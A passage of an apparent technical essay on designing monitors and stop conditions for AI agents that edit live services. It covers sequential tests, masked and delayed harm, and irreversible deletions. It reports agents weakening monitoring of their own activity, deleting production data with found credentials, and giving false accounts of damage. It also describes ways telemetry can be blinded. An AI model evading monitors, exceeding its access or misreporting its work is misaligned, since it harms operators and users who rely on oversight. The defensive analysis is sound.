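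The operator can also set the limit from past healthy sessions. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for monitoring agents' own steps, uses the highest score each run reaches. To do the same with telemetry, the operator replays the sessions, records the highest W in each, and chooses a limit that only an acceptable share of sessions exceed. The replay includes the service's real bursts, but to be 95% confident that the false-stop rate is below 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 independent healthy sessions without a single false stop.

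Nobody knows the normal error rate exactly, which also makes the threshold hard to set. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) simulated a CUSUM designed to raise a false alarm every 100 observations on average. Even when they estimated the normal level from 1,000 past observations, the actual average interval between false alarms varied substantially from one estimate to the next. They propose resampling the past data many times, calculating the threshold for each resample, and choosing one high enough for, say, 90% of them. They found that this slowed detection only modestly.

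For the busy checkout service, an hour of history contains about 360 failures, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 10%. With one request every ten seconds, a whole day would contain only about four failures, and a day that happened to have just one would give an estimate of 0.012% instead of 0.05%. Response times are also a problem because a few are extremely long, which skews the data. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) found that a CUSUM designed for bell-shaped data can raise false alarms much more or much less often than intended when the data are skewed.

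Daily cycles and sales are the remaining problem, and comparing against a control group removes most of their effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) shows how to make this comparison using only the errors. Suppose 5% of servers have the agent's edit and another 5%, the control group, don't. If the edit is harmless, the next error is equally likely to come from either group. A sale may triple the number of errors per minute, but it doesn't change those odds. After the bad edit, about 98% of the two groups' errors come from the edited servers. The operator checks the split after every error and has to decide how uneven it must become before the agent is halted.

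### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. A monitor repeats the test every few seconds, and each repetition is another chance for random variation to cause a false alarm. Lindon, Ham and colleagues (2024) note in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* that an ordinary test is certain to raise a false alarm if it is repeated for long enough.

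False alarms can accumulate quickly when a test is repeated as data arrive. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) generated 100 pairs of data streams with no difference between them and applied tests at the 5% level after every new pair of values, up to 5,000. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised false alarms in 64 of the 100 runs and the standard Mann–Whitney test in 57, while their own sequential test raised none.

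Sequential tests of this kind are anytime-valid, meaning that the false-alarm guarantee holds however often the operator checks. Such a test can be understood as a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets, at fair odds, that the next error will come from the edited servers. If the edit is harmless, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the betting continues. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) formalizes the stake as an "e-process", a non-negative quantity whose expected value, while nothing is wrong, is at most 1 whenever the observer chooses to stop.

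In the simplest version of Lindon and Malek's test, the stake after n errors, all from the edited servers, is 2ⁿ ÷ (n + 1). To keep the chance of a false stop to at most 0.1% per edit, the monitor halts the agent when the stake reaches 1,000. The stake is 585 after 13 errors and 1,092 after 14, so the monitor halts the agent at the 14th error. The edited servers handle 10 requests a second and produce an error every five seconds, so this takes about 70 seconds. That is much slower than CUSUM's two seconds, but the edit has reached only 5% of the traffic and only 14 customers have had a failed payment. A burst of failures confined to one group could still make the test give a wrong result, because the test treats errors as independent.

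Some approximate corrections for continuous checking prevent fewer false alarms than exact ones. In a simulation with no real effect, *AV-AIVAT* (2026) found that continuously checking an ordinary interval gave a false alarm 61% of the time. An anytime-valid interval with an exact guarantee gave no false alarms, while one valid only for large samples gave them 10.4% of the time.

A test that starts with the agent's edit works less well for damage that appears much later, because by then the monitor has lost most of its stake on hours of healthy data. CUSUM avoids this problem because W never falls below zero. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) combines the two ideas by starting a new bet at every observation and adding up the stakes. If the limit on the total is 1,000, the average gap between false alarms is at least 1,000 observations. The operator doesn't need to know the distribution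 of the data or assume independence, but does need a ceiling on the normal error rate that holds at every moment, including just after another failure. Bursts therefore still require a higher ceiling.

### Netflix's release tests

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian built their test for Netflix, whose engineers try new versions of the app on a randomly chosen group of users while a control group keeps the old version. The engineers had been running ordinary statistical tests repeatedly to catch faults early.

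The Netflix test compares whole distributions instead of means. For each group it estimates, for every possible value, the share of measurements at or below that value. Around each estimate it draws a confidence band whose half-width after n measurements is:

0.85 × √((ln ln(e × n) + 0.8 × ln(1612 ÷ α)) ÷ n)

Here α is the chance that the true distribution ever leaves the band, and each group gets half of the total allowance. With a total of 1% and 10,000 measurements in each group, the bands extend 3 percentage points either way. The test has two stopping rules:

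- Reject the new version as soon as the two bands separate at any value, in the harmful direction if the engineer has specified one.
- Accept it as soon as the bands show that any harmful difference is smaller than a chosen tolerance at every value.

Otherwise the test continues. Without the second rule, the test of a harmless release might never end. For an agent's edit, meeting this rule could be the condition for extending the edit from 5% of the servers to the rest.

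In the first case study, a new version increased the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. The test flagged this at the 1% level after about 65 seconds. By 100 seconds, it estimated that the median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds, and the 75th percentile by between 51 and 635 milliseconds. In the second case study, a bug stopped videos from playing on several types of device. Failed plays sent no signal, so the test compared the gaps between successful starts in the two groups, and it detected the fault in 11.08 seconds. According to the researchers, the existing approach would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

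The researchers chose to present these two successes and gave no count of the faults the system missed. The system also alerted developers instead of stopping anything itself. Still, its speed is impressive, especially under a strict limit on false alarms.

A test of the whole distribution can be slow to detect damage confined to a small part of it. With the faulty cache that makes 3% of checkouts wait 1.8 seconds, the bands separate at the 1% level only after about 40,000 requests in each group, which takes over an hour at 10 requests a second. If the operator had decided in advance to count requests slower than one second, 14 slow requests on the edited servers would be enough even at the 0.1% level, which would take about 47 seconds. It therefore makes sense to run a narrow test for each kind of damage the operator can foresee and a distribution test for the rest.

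Data from before the edit can also speed up a test. Lindon, Ham and colleagues halved the average number of samples their sequential test needed by adjusting for each device's performance before its software changed.

### Many metrics and little traffic

If 20 independent metrics each have a 1% chance of a false stop, together they will halt 18% of healthy sessions. The usual remedy is to divide the total allowed chance of a false stop equally among the metrics, so a total of 0.1% becomes 0.005% for each. This adds ln 20, or 3.0, to each limit. For the checkout edit, reaching the higher limit takes another 55 requests, or about 0.3 seconds.

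Alternatively, Shin and colleagues' method can average the e-detectors for several metrics, because the average of valid e-detectors is also valid, even if the metrics are related. Evidence of damage grows exponentially, so a single bad metric soon dominates the average. Damage that appears in several metrics triggers the stop sooner.

Limits become a burden to maintain when there are many services. Google sorts requests into about five classes with shared objectives, and strongly advises against choosing separate parameters for each of 100 services. If an agent can write to all 100, its allowance for false stops would still need to be divided among them.

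Low traffic is harder to deal with because no statistical method can make up for missing data. If the checkout service received one request every ten seconds, it would receive 259,200 in 30 days. The limit for one false stop in that time would be ln(259,200), or 12.5, and the expected delay would be 229 requests, or 38 minutes, which is hardly better than the burn-rate alert. Google gives the more extreme example of a service with 10 requests an hour and a 99.9% objective, where a single failure produces a burn rate of 1,000 and uses 13.9% of the monthly budget.

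Google's remedies include combining related services and generating artificial traffic. One test purchase a second would cut the time damage takes to show from 38 minutes to about four, if the fault affects test purchases as much as real ones. If it doesn't, the successful test purchases will hide real customers' failed ones. The operator can also slow the agent down. If damage takes 38 minutes to show, the agent can wait an hour between edits, or make them only when the service is busy. Otherwise several edits may take effect before damage from the first one shows.

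### Baselines that come to treat damage as normal

Many monitoring tools keep updating their baseline, for example by comparing today's error rate with the average of the past week. This reduces false stops when traffic patterns change, but gradual damage also raises the baseline and can go undetected. Suppose the rule fires when today's rate is three times the average of the previous seven days, and an agent makes one edit a day that raises the error rate by 10%. Today's rate is then always about 1.4 times the weekly average, so the rule never fires. After 39 days the error rate has risen from 0.05% to 2%, an increase that would have triggered the rule if a single edit had caused it.

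The problem is worse if the damage is already there when monitoring begins. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, designed a test for the case where neither the normal nor the damaged distribution is known. They point out that a change at the start cannot be distinguished from no change. A baseline should therefore come from a period before the agent had write access. Only a person should update it, and only after checking that the new level is acceptable and was not caused by the agent.

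Burn rates are useful here because they are measured against the SLO rather than recent history. In the daily-edits example, Google's slowest rule, a burn rate of 1 over three days, would fire in the second week. An operator can use this rule to catch gradual deterioration and a fast CUSUM to catch sudden damage.

### Choosing and revising a limit

For the checkout service, the operator could proceed as follows:

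1. Estimate the cost of a false stop, the cost of a minute of damage and the share of sessions that do harm, then calculate the affordable false-stop rate. If the share of harmful sessions is a guess, repeat the calculation with a figure ten times lower.
2. Choose the smallest damage that justifies a stop, such as an error rate of 0.5%, or a burn rate of 5.
3. Measure the normal error rate over several weeks before the agent has write access, and freeze it as the baseline.
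4. Use an anytime-valid comparison with a control group for edits that can start on a few servers, and a CUSUM on the whole service for everything else. Keep a slow burn-rate rule for gradual damage.
5. Divide the false-stop allowance among the metrics and calculate the first limits, such as 20 for a single CUSUM.
6. Replay healthy telemetry that includes sales, provider outages and quiet nights. If there are too many false stops, first look for bursts or retries that count the same fault several times, and only then raise the limit.
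7. Run the rule for a few weeks without letting it halt anything, and measure its catch rate in drills with deliberate faults.
8. After each false or missed stop, test any proposed new limit against all the recorded incidents, not only the latest one. Otherwise every false stop becomes a reason to raise the limit, and the operator finds out that it is too high only when an agent does damage.
9. Repeat the replay whenever traffic, the service or the agent's permissions change substantially.

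## Harm that shows late or not at all

A CUSUM rule needs about two seconds of data to detect the faulty checkout edit. The agent would keep working much longer than that, because the data take time to appear and reach the monitor, and the halt takes time to carry out. Some damage never appears in the data.

### Where the time goes

Detection delay has five parts. The table gives illustrative figures for the checkout edit, which makes four requests fail every second. The figures are for a service that retries a failed payment for 20 seconds before recording an error, and a monitor that uses a simple one-minute average instead of a CUSUM.

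| Part | What happens | Seconds | Failed requests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset of a visible effect | The service retries payments before recording errors | 20 | 80 |
| Collection | Error counts travel from the servers to the monitor | 15 | 140 |
| Averaging window | The monitor gathers a full minute of counts | 60 | 380 |
| Alarm evaluation | The rule waits for its next scheduled run | 5 | 400 |
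| Enforcement | The agent's credentials stop working | 8 | 432 |

The total is 108 seconds and about 430 failed requests. In that time, an agent that acts every five seconds takes 21 more actions. These actions may matter more than the failed requests, because any of them could do new damage or build on the faulty edit, and someone has to review them all afterwards.

Replacing the averaging window with a CUSUM would cut that delay from 60 seconds to about two, and the total to 50 seconds, 200 failed requests and ten further actions. After that, better statistics can save almost no time, and the operator would do better to collect the counts more often or revoke credentials faster.

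Monitoring can take more than an hour to detect harm. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in October 2025. Some load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began to produce connection errors at 5:30 a.m., and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52.

Damage to stored data can take weeks to show. Google's *Data Integrity* describes a case at Google Music, where a new version of a data-deletion program first ran on 6 February 2012. It wrongly removed about 600,000 references to audio files, affecting 21,000 users, but nobody noticed until a user reported skipped tracks on 6 March. Google also reviewed 19 of its data recovery efforts, and the hardest involved low-grade corruption or deletion that was discovered weeks or months after the bug's release. A program that deletes ten rows a minute removes about 300,000 in three weeks, though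 no single minute looks unusual.

### Ways to hide damage

Masked harm is damage that the chosen measurements don't show. A global average is probably the most common cause. Suppose an agent breaks every payment in a region that sends 0.1% of the checkout traffic. The overall error rate rises from 0.05% to 0.15%, well below the 0.5% that the rule is tuned to detect. Google's three-day burn-rate rule would fire after about a day and a half, when about 26,000 payments had failed. A separate CUSUM for that region would trigger a stop after nine failed payments in a row, about 45 seconds after the failures began.

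Retries hide damage by turning failures into slower successes. If an edit makes one in five calls to the payment provider fail, and the service tries each payment up to four times, only 0.16% of checkouts fail (0.2⁴, assuming the attempts are independent), but the provider receives about 25% more calls. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, warns in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (2021) that a team watching only its everyday error rate may conclude that more retries are better, even though retries also make a small outage more likely to grow into a large one. Counting failed first attempts would show the 20% failure rate immediately.

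A cache, which stores recent copies of data, can keep serving them after the original is gone. Suppose the agent deletes the product catalogue at 14:00 and the shop keeps copies of its product pages for an hour. Customers still see the pages, and the error rate stays normal until the copies expire at 15:00. By then the agent may have taken another 720 actions, so anyone who starts with its latest edits will be looking for the cause in the wrong place.

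Spare capacity can disappear without any effect on customers. If the checkout service runs on five servers and needs three at its busiest, an agent can shut down two to save money and nothing will seem to change. When another server fails a week later, the remaining two can't handle peak traffic, and the operator will probably blame the hardware. The number of spare servers and the age of the last usable backup are therefore worth measuring directly.

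A fault can also produce responses that look like successes. An edit might make the checkout service return an error page with a success status code, which a monitor counts as a good request. AWS's customer-support site had a related problem during the October outage. The site could bypass an account-data system if requests to it failed, but the system returned invalid responses instead, so the bypass didn't activate and legitimate users were locked out for almost three hours.

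Lost traffic is the most misleading case because it can make the metrics look better. If an edit hides the payment button from 40% of customers, checkout requests fall from 200 a second to 120, and failures fall from six a minute to fewer than four, while the error rate stays the same. Operators would see the loss only by comparing completed checkouts with the number expected at that hour, or with the number of customers who filled a basket.

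### Gray failure

Health checks, automatic tests of whether a component responds, have a similar weakness. Peng Huang and colleagues introduced the term "gray failure" in 2017 for faults that harm users while the system's failure detectors report that it is healthy. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) summarizes their work and lists examples such as random packet loss, memory leaks and capacity pressure. In *Gray Failure*, a talk about Microsoft's Azure, Li and Huang (2024) call the gap between what users experience and what the detectors report "differential observability".

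Whether a check detects harm often depends on where it runs. In an example from The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020), probes inside a data centre show a service working perfectly while its users spend an hour trying to get through an overwhelmed firewall. An agent that edits a firewall rule could cause the same problem for the checkout service. The health check would pass because it runs behind the firewall, and the error rate would stay low because blocked requests never reach the servers that count errors.

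Health checks can also fail when the component they test is healthy. During the AWS outage, the system that checks load balancers brought new servers into use before their network connections were ready. Its checks then alternated between failing and passing, even where the equipment was healthy, and automation took working capacity out of service. Errors subsided after engineers switched that automation off. This is a reason to only halt the agent when a health check is doubtful, since a mistaken halt usually does much less harm than a mistaken removal of servers.

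### Overload that outlasts its cause

The damage may continue even if the stop works correctly. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes failures in which a trigger pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the trigger is gone. Overload is the standard example.

Slides published by USENIX, a computing association, describe a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. Suppose an agent's edit halves that capacity to 500, so a queue grows by 250 requests a second, and customers' apps give up on a request after ten seconds and send it once more. The first requests time out 30 seconds after the edit. From then on the apps send 1,500 requests a second, and within a few seconds the queue is too long to clear even if the service returns to full capacity.

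If the operator halts the agent and reverses the edit after 108 seconds, capacity returns to 1,000 requests a second but the load stays at 1,500. The servers are busy answering requests that the apps have already abandoned. To recover, the operator has to cut new requests below 500 a second, so that the total stays within capacity even if the apps send each one twice. In a simulation of a similar "retry storm" in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue had not emptied 600 seconds after the load fell.

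These failures seem to be rare but severe. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) covers 22 examples at 11 organisations, one from Twitter and the rest from a search of hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them, and outages most often lasted between four and ten hours. About 45% of the triggers were existing bugs or engineers' errors, such as a bad configuration change. An agent with write access can make the same kinds of mistake. Engineers directly reduced the load in over 55% of cases, for example by dropping requests.

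The October 2025 outage followed this pattern, although ordinary automation triggered it, not an AI agent. At 11:48 p.m., a fault in the system that manages internet addresses made a database service unreachable. Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the system that manages AWS's physical servers then had to renew its "leases" on a huge number of them at once. This took so long that leases timed out before the work could finish, which created more work. AWS said it had no established procedure for recovering from this situation. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting some of the machines. After a further backlog in the network, launches of new servers returned to normal only at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the original repair.

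An operator who gives agents write access should therefore have such a procedure ready, including which requests to drop first. Metastable failure also makes it harder to find the responsible agent. Halting agents one at a time and watching for an improvement works only if the service recovers when the right one stops. In a metastable failure, the errors continue even after that agent stops, so the operator could wrongly rule it out and go on to halt several others.

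### How long silent failures last

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a single personal-assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system had a fault while all the automated indicators looked healthy. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. Wu reports that failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, although one of the outages described lasted only nine hours. A person looking at the system's output discovered about 70% of the failures.

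In one incident, an agent damaged the system it worked on by writing notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md to record that a task was complete. Any text in that file activated a special mode in which the model replied with only an acknowledgement, and the messaging gateway deleted those acknowledgements before sending. Users received no replies for 13 hours. Every component was working as designed, so a health check on any one of them would have passed, but the ratio of replies delivered to messages received would have fallen to zero at once.

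Most of Wu's other incidents, such as scripting errors, forgotten deployment steps and a failed backup, are less relevant to damage by agents. In one, a bug fed a language model error messages instead of news, and the model wrote a confident report about a crisis at Hugging Face that never happened. That incident is still a reason not to base a stop condition on a model's summary of the logs. Wu selected only silent failures, so the study can't show what share of failures are silent. The 70% may also reflect an unusually attentive owner.

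Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them. The checks added afterwards would wholly or partly block 13 from recurring. Stop conditions that an operator derives from past incidents will probably also be better at catching repeats than new kinds of incident.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) covers a broader sample of 50 incidents, 14 of which are composites invented to fill gaps. Of the 36 public cases, 19 were silent, meaning no alert fired and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The median detection time for all 36 was 72 hours. Most of these cases involve bad output, such as a lawyer's brief with invented citations or an airline chatbot's description of a refund policy the airline didn't have, rather than damage to a system. A second person checked the types Bajaj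 assigned to 20 of the incidents, but apparently didn't check which ones were silent. The paper also needs some care because its reference list attaches the identifier of Wu's paper to a different title and authors.

The cases closest to an agent breaking a live service are Bajaj's four infrastructure failures. None was silent, and the median detection time was two hours. This is only mildly encouraging, because if half of all infrastructure failures were silent, a sample of four would still include no silent ones one time in 16. Two hours is also long enough for the checkout service to lose about 28,000 extra requests. Neither study includes failures that nobody has noticed yet, so both probably understate how long a failure can stay silent.

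### Remedies

Test purchases, or synthetic probes, add traffic to a quiet service and can also detect faults. A probe could place an order every minute from outside the data centre, in each region, and then confirm that the order and the payment both exist. This would quickly reveal a firewall that blocks traffic, a ruined region or an apology page labelled as a success. Probes are much worse at finding partial faults. If an edit makes 2% of checkouts fail, one probe a minute has a 30% chance of missing the fault for an hour. A probe must also bypass the cache, or it may receive an old copy of data that no longer exists.

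Data invariants are rules that stored data should always satisfy, for example that every paid order has a matching payment. Google checks invariants in Gmail's data, and Gmail's developers expect the checks to reveal bugs within 24 hours if they make the data inconsistent. The checks use a significant portion of Gmail's computing resources, and Google splits the largest into 10 to 14 parts and runs one each day. Overly strict checks also fail on legitimate changes, and engineers eventually abandon them, so Google recommends checking only invariants whose violation would be devastating for users. Comparing the database with its replicas would not reveal a mistaken deletion, because the deletion spreads to every replica.

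A full check that takes a day is too slow to halt an agent, but the operator can check each record within seconds of the agent writing it and leave effects on other records to the nightly run. Google also suggests an alert when deletions across all users reach an extreme level, such as ten times the 95th percentile. That would catch a sudden mass deletion but not the loss of ten rows a minute. A daily limit on each agent's deletions would catch the slow loss too, since ten rows a minute comes to 14,400 a day.

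Some harm has an early indicator, a measurement that changes before users notice anything. In the overload example, the queue starts growing immediately, but the first errors appear only seconds before the queue becomes too long to clear, so a rule based on errors would almost certainly fire too late. Queue length is normally too indirect a signal for an automatic halt, but it makes sense to halt the agent when the expected wait approaches the customers' ten-second limit.

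Another early indicator is the percentage of records changed by a batch job, which processes many records at once. Google engineers watched this percentage when they released a new version, according to the company's *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil*, and a delay in a batch job rarely affects users immediately. If a nightly job usually changes 1% of customer records but changes 30% after an agent's edit, the operator can withhold the results from the shop.

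An observation period between edits helps on busy services as well as quiet ones. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to alerts, waits for a set period after each attempted repair to see whether the problem is gone. Given the delays in the table, a two-minute wait after each edit would prevent all 21 further actions, but a task with 100 edits would then take at least three hours and 20 minutes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect traditional waiting periods to become bottlenecks as AI increases the number of software changes, and want automated checks that assess a system's health faster.

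The wait for harm to show should probably depend on the action. Reading a log needs no wait. An edit to data behind a one-hour cache needs a wait of an hour, or a shorter cache lifetime while the agent is working. No practical wait would have caught the Google Music deletions, which went unnoticed for a month.

User reports are the last resort, but they can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. Google's Detectr uses a language model to collect complaints from social media, support requests and forums. It discards irrelevant posts, groups related ones into possible outages, filters out noisy groups and writes a report for the responsible team. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say it has been the main way of escalating many outages and has cut the time that outages affect customers by hundreds of hours in total. They give no figures for its detection times or false alarms, so it is hard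 to judge how well Detectr would work as a trigger for stopping an agent.

Detectr depends on users noticing the harm and complaining, so it can only be a backstop. Still, a cluster of complaints about failed payments would justify suspending agents' write access to the checkout service while an engineer investigates. Fully automatic halts in response to complaints are riskier, since a few people posting false ones could trigger them.

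### Keeping telemetry out of the agent's reach

All these remedies fail if the agent can change the measurements. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own activity. An agent can also weaken monitoring by accident, for example by deleting a log to free disk space.

Like the stop rule, telemetry and the programs that collect it must therefore be outside the agent's write access. This is harder to ensure for the service itself, because an agent with permission to edit the checkout code can change what the service records as an error, even if it can't touch the monitoring system. At least one important measurement should come from a component the agent can't edit, such as the load balancer in front of the service or the payment provider's own records. If the provider reports 190 payments a second and the shop records 120 orders, something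 is wrong even if the error rate looks normal.

Alarms also need to be independent of the damaged service. In the nine-hour outage that Wu describes, a filter for quiet hours silenced both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies. Wu's rule after that incident was that an alert about a failed gateway must not go through that gateway.

Restricting permissions can prevent a monitor from detecting damage. During Wu's 60-day backup failure, the operating system blocked some diagnostic tools, which then returned empty results that looked normal. A monitor should report "access denied" separately from "nothing found", and the stop condition should treat a denial as an alarm, just like missing data. Regular test orders also help, because if they continue while the number of recorded orders falls to zero, either the service or its telemetry has broken. The agent should stop in both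 cases.

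## Irreversible actions that finish before any alarm

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how it happened. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file to send a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume.

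Telemetry could not have shown anything until the database stopped answering. Requests would then have failed almost at once, and a monitor with the checkout service's CUSUM and other delays would have halted the agent about 50 seconds later. Even a halt after two seconds would not have helped, because the agent had already sent its only request and Railway's servers were carrying it out.

A copy that the agent couldn't reach saved the data. PocketOS first went back to a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. It recovered its data two days later, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not customers have set up their own.

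In September 2026, a developer reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

A developer asked an agent to refresh a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing, and the agent wrote a script to delete the old one first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to another place on the disk, and the script followed them into the live project. According to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the script deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror. It also damaged the project's Git history (the record of earlier versions), and the developer had no up-to-date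 copy elsewhere. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the agent had completed ten earlier tasks in the same project without trouble. That is weak evidence of safety, since ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as one in four.

Unlike the PocketOS deletion, this one lasted long enough to interrupt. If the script ran at an even pace, it removed about 470 live files a second. The task called for no deletions in the live project, so a count of deletions there would have risen as soon as the script followed a junction. Stopping the script ten seconds later would have limited the loss to about 4,700 files. This would have required killing the script itself, because revoking the agent's credentials would not have stopped a program already running on the developer's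 computer.

### Loss in one step and loss over time

The difference between the two incidents fits into a formula:

loss = loss from the first step + (rate of further loss × delay)

In the formula, the delay is the time to detection, and the rate includes only losses that would end if the operator halted the agent and, where possible, reversed its latest change. The total can't exceed what there was to lose. The table applies the formula to both incidents and to the faulty checkout edit, using the 108-second delay worked out earlier and a much shorter one.

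| Case | First step | Rate of further loss | Loss if halted after 108 seconds | Loss if halted after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout edit | Almost nothing | 3.9 extra failed requests a second | About 420 requests | About 39 requests |
| September files | One file | About 470 files a second | All 48,218 files | About 4,700 files |
| PocketOS | The whole database | Zero | The whole database | The whole database |

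A stop condition limits harm that repeats or spreads, but it does nothing about harm done in a single step, such as by dropping a table, emailing every customer or publishing a password. Sending a payment is also a single step, although a refund can offset it afterwards.

Halting the agent can still help after an irreversible action, because the agent may make recovery harder if it keeps running. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse while trying to fix it. On many disks, the contents of a deleted file survive until something overwrites them, so every file the agent writes afterwards reduces the chance of recovering the deleted one.

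### How much of the damage is permanent

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing files. In 158 of them the agent did confirmed harm, and in another 49 somebody demonstrated an attack. The paper studied the consequences of these 207 reports, since the rest described weaknesses. Where the outcome was known, 40% involved permanent loss of all (23%) or part (17%) of the affected data. In another 29%, recovery took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups, and 31% were easy to reverse.

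Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where this was known. If that figure and the 40% rate of permanent data loss applied to the same reports, at least 23% of users would have noticed immediately and still lost data for good. The two figures cover different subsets of reports, so the overlap is unknown, but noticing quickly evidently didn't prevent the loss for many users.

The agents usually did not acknowledge the damage they had caused, so operators cannot rely on them to report it. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as fake test results or made-up recovery steps.

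All these percentages come from reports that people chose to post. People who quickly restore a file rarely post about it, so 40% is probably too high for file accidents in general. An AI agent also did the first labelling of most of the reports, although the researchers reviewed its work.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, avoided the reporting problem by causing the damage themselves. They scripted 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or updating every row instead of a few, and ran them without an AI on four database engines (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite). With no preparation for recovery, 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of mistake and engine permanently destroyed rows they had marked as protected. With the minimum backup that each engine's documentation describes, none of them did.

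The team also repeated the damaging runs with a ten-minute wait before recovery, which made no difference on any of the four engines. Data was recovered if it had a backup and was otherwise lost immediately, so a faster alarm would not have saved any more data.

The perfect recovery record comes from backups that Kaya and colleagues took just before each mistake, with no legitimate writes in between. They therefore tested whether the documented procedure works, not how much a real company would lose. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore, so user accounts on those systems need a separate check after recovery from an agent's mistake.

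In the second part of the study, agents running on small open-weight models worked on nine database engines in 9,468 trials, without backups. Many tasks contained a trap, such as a request to free disk space or to clean up the staging data. The main measure was the share of trials in which protected rows were lost and the engine's own undo features could not restore them. On the core tasks with default permissions, this share ranged from none of 432 trials on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite.

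Agents working on Cassandra destroyed protected rows in 14% of trials, but Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and those snapshots restored all the rows. On ClickHouse, agents destroyed protected rows in 16% of trials, and the loss was permanent in 4%, partly because ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds.

The researchers list many caveats. They added the recovery step for these two engines after seeing the first results, and ran it seconds after the mistake, while ClickHouse's recovery window was still open. They had purged MySQL's change log before each trial, so a real MySQL server might recover more. In more than half of the trials with permanent loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. They tested no frontier models, and the models they did test struggled with ordinary tasks on several engines. The percentages are therefore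 weak evidence of how often a current commercial agent would do this, but the undo features should work the same way whichever model issues the command.

### The last point from which recovery is possible

Control engineers have a similar problem with machines that can become impossible to recover before any sensor registers damage. Their approach, runtime assurance, is to intervene at the last point where recovery is still possible. A well-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple, verified controller, and a switch between them.

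The complex controller normally runs the machine. At each step, the switch checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety if the complex one kept control until the next check. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over immediately.

A car travelling at 20 metres a second, with a simple controller that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the switch checks every half second, the car can travel another 10 metres before the next check. The simple controller therefore has to take over when an obstacle is 50 metres away, while every measurement of damage is still zero.

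Some software problems also require action before any damage shows. Suppose an agent's job writes 2 gigabytes a minute to a disk with 60 gigabytes free, and stopping the job and clearing space takes five minutes. The operator has to act before free space falls to 10 gigabytes, which happens after 25 minutes, while the service is still healthy.

A deletion must be caught before the command runs, so something outside the agent has to hold the command and check whether a recent, complete copy of the data would survive it. The PocketOS request would have failed this check because the nearest backups were on the volume the agent was deleting.

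Simplex is hard to apply to software because it relies on equations that predict what the machine can do next, and software rarely comes with any. A check that trusted the September script's description would have approved the deletion of an old mirror. A cautious operator can instead assume that the agent might issue any command its permissions allow. Under that assumption, an agent with a token that can delete the production volume could do so with its next command, so the operator has to remove the permission or make the deletion recoverable.

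### Making the first step recoverable

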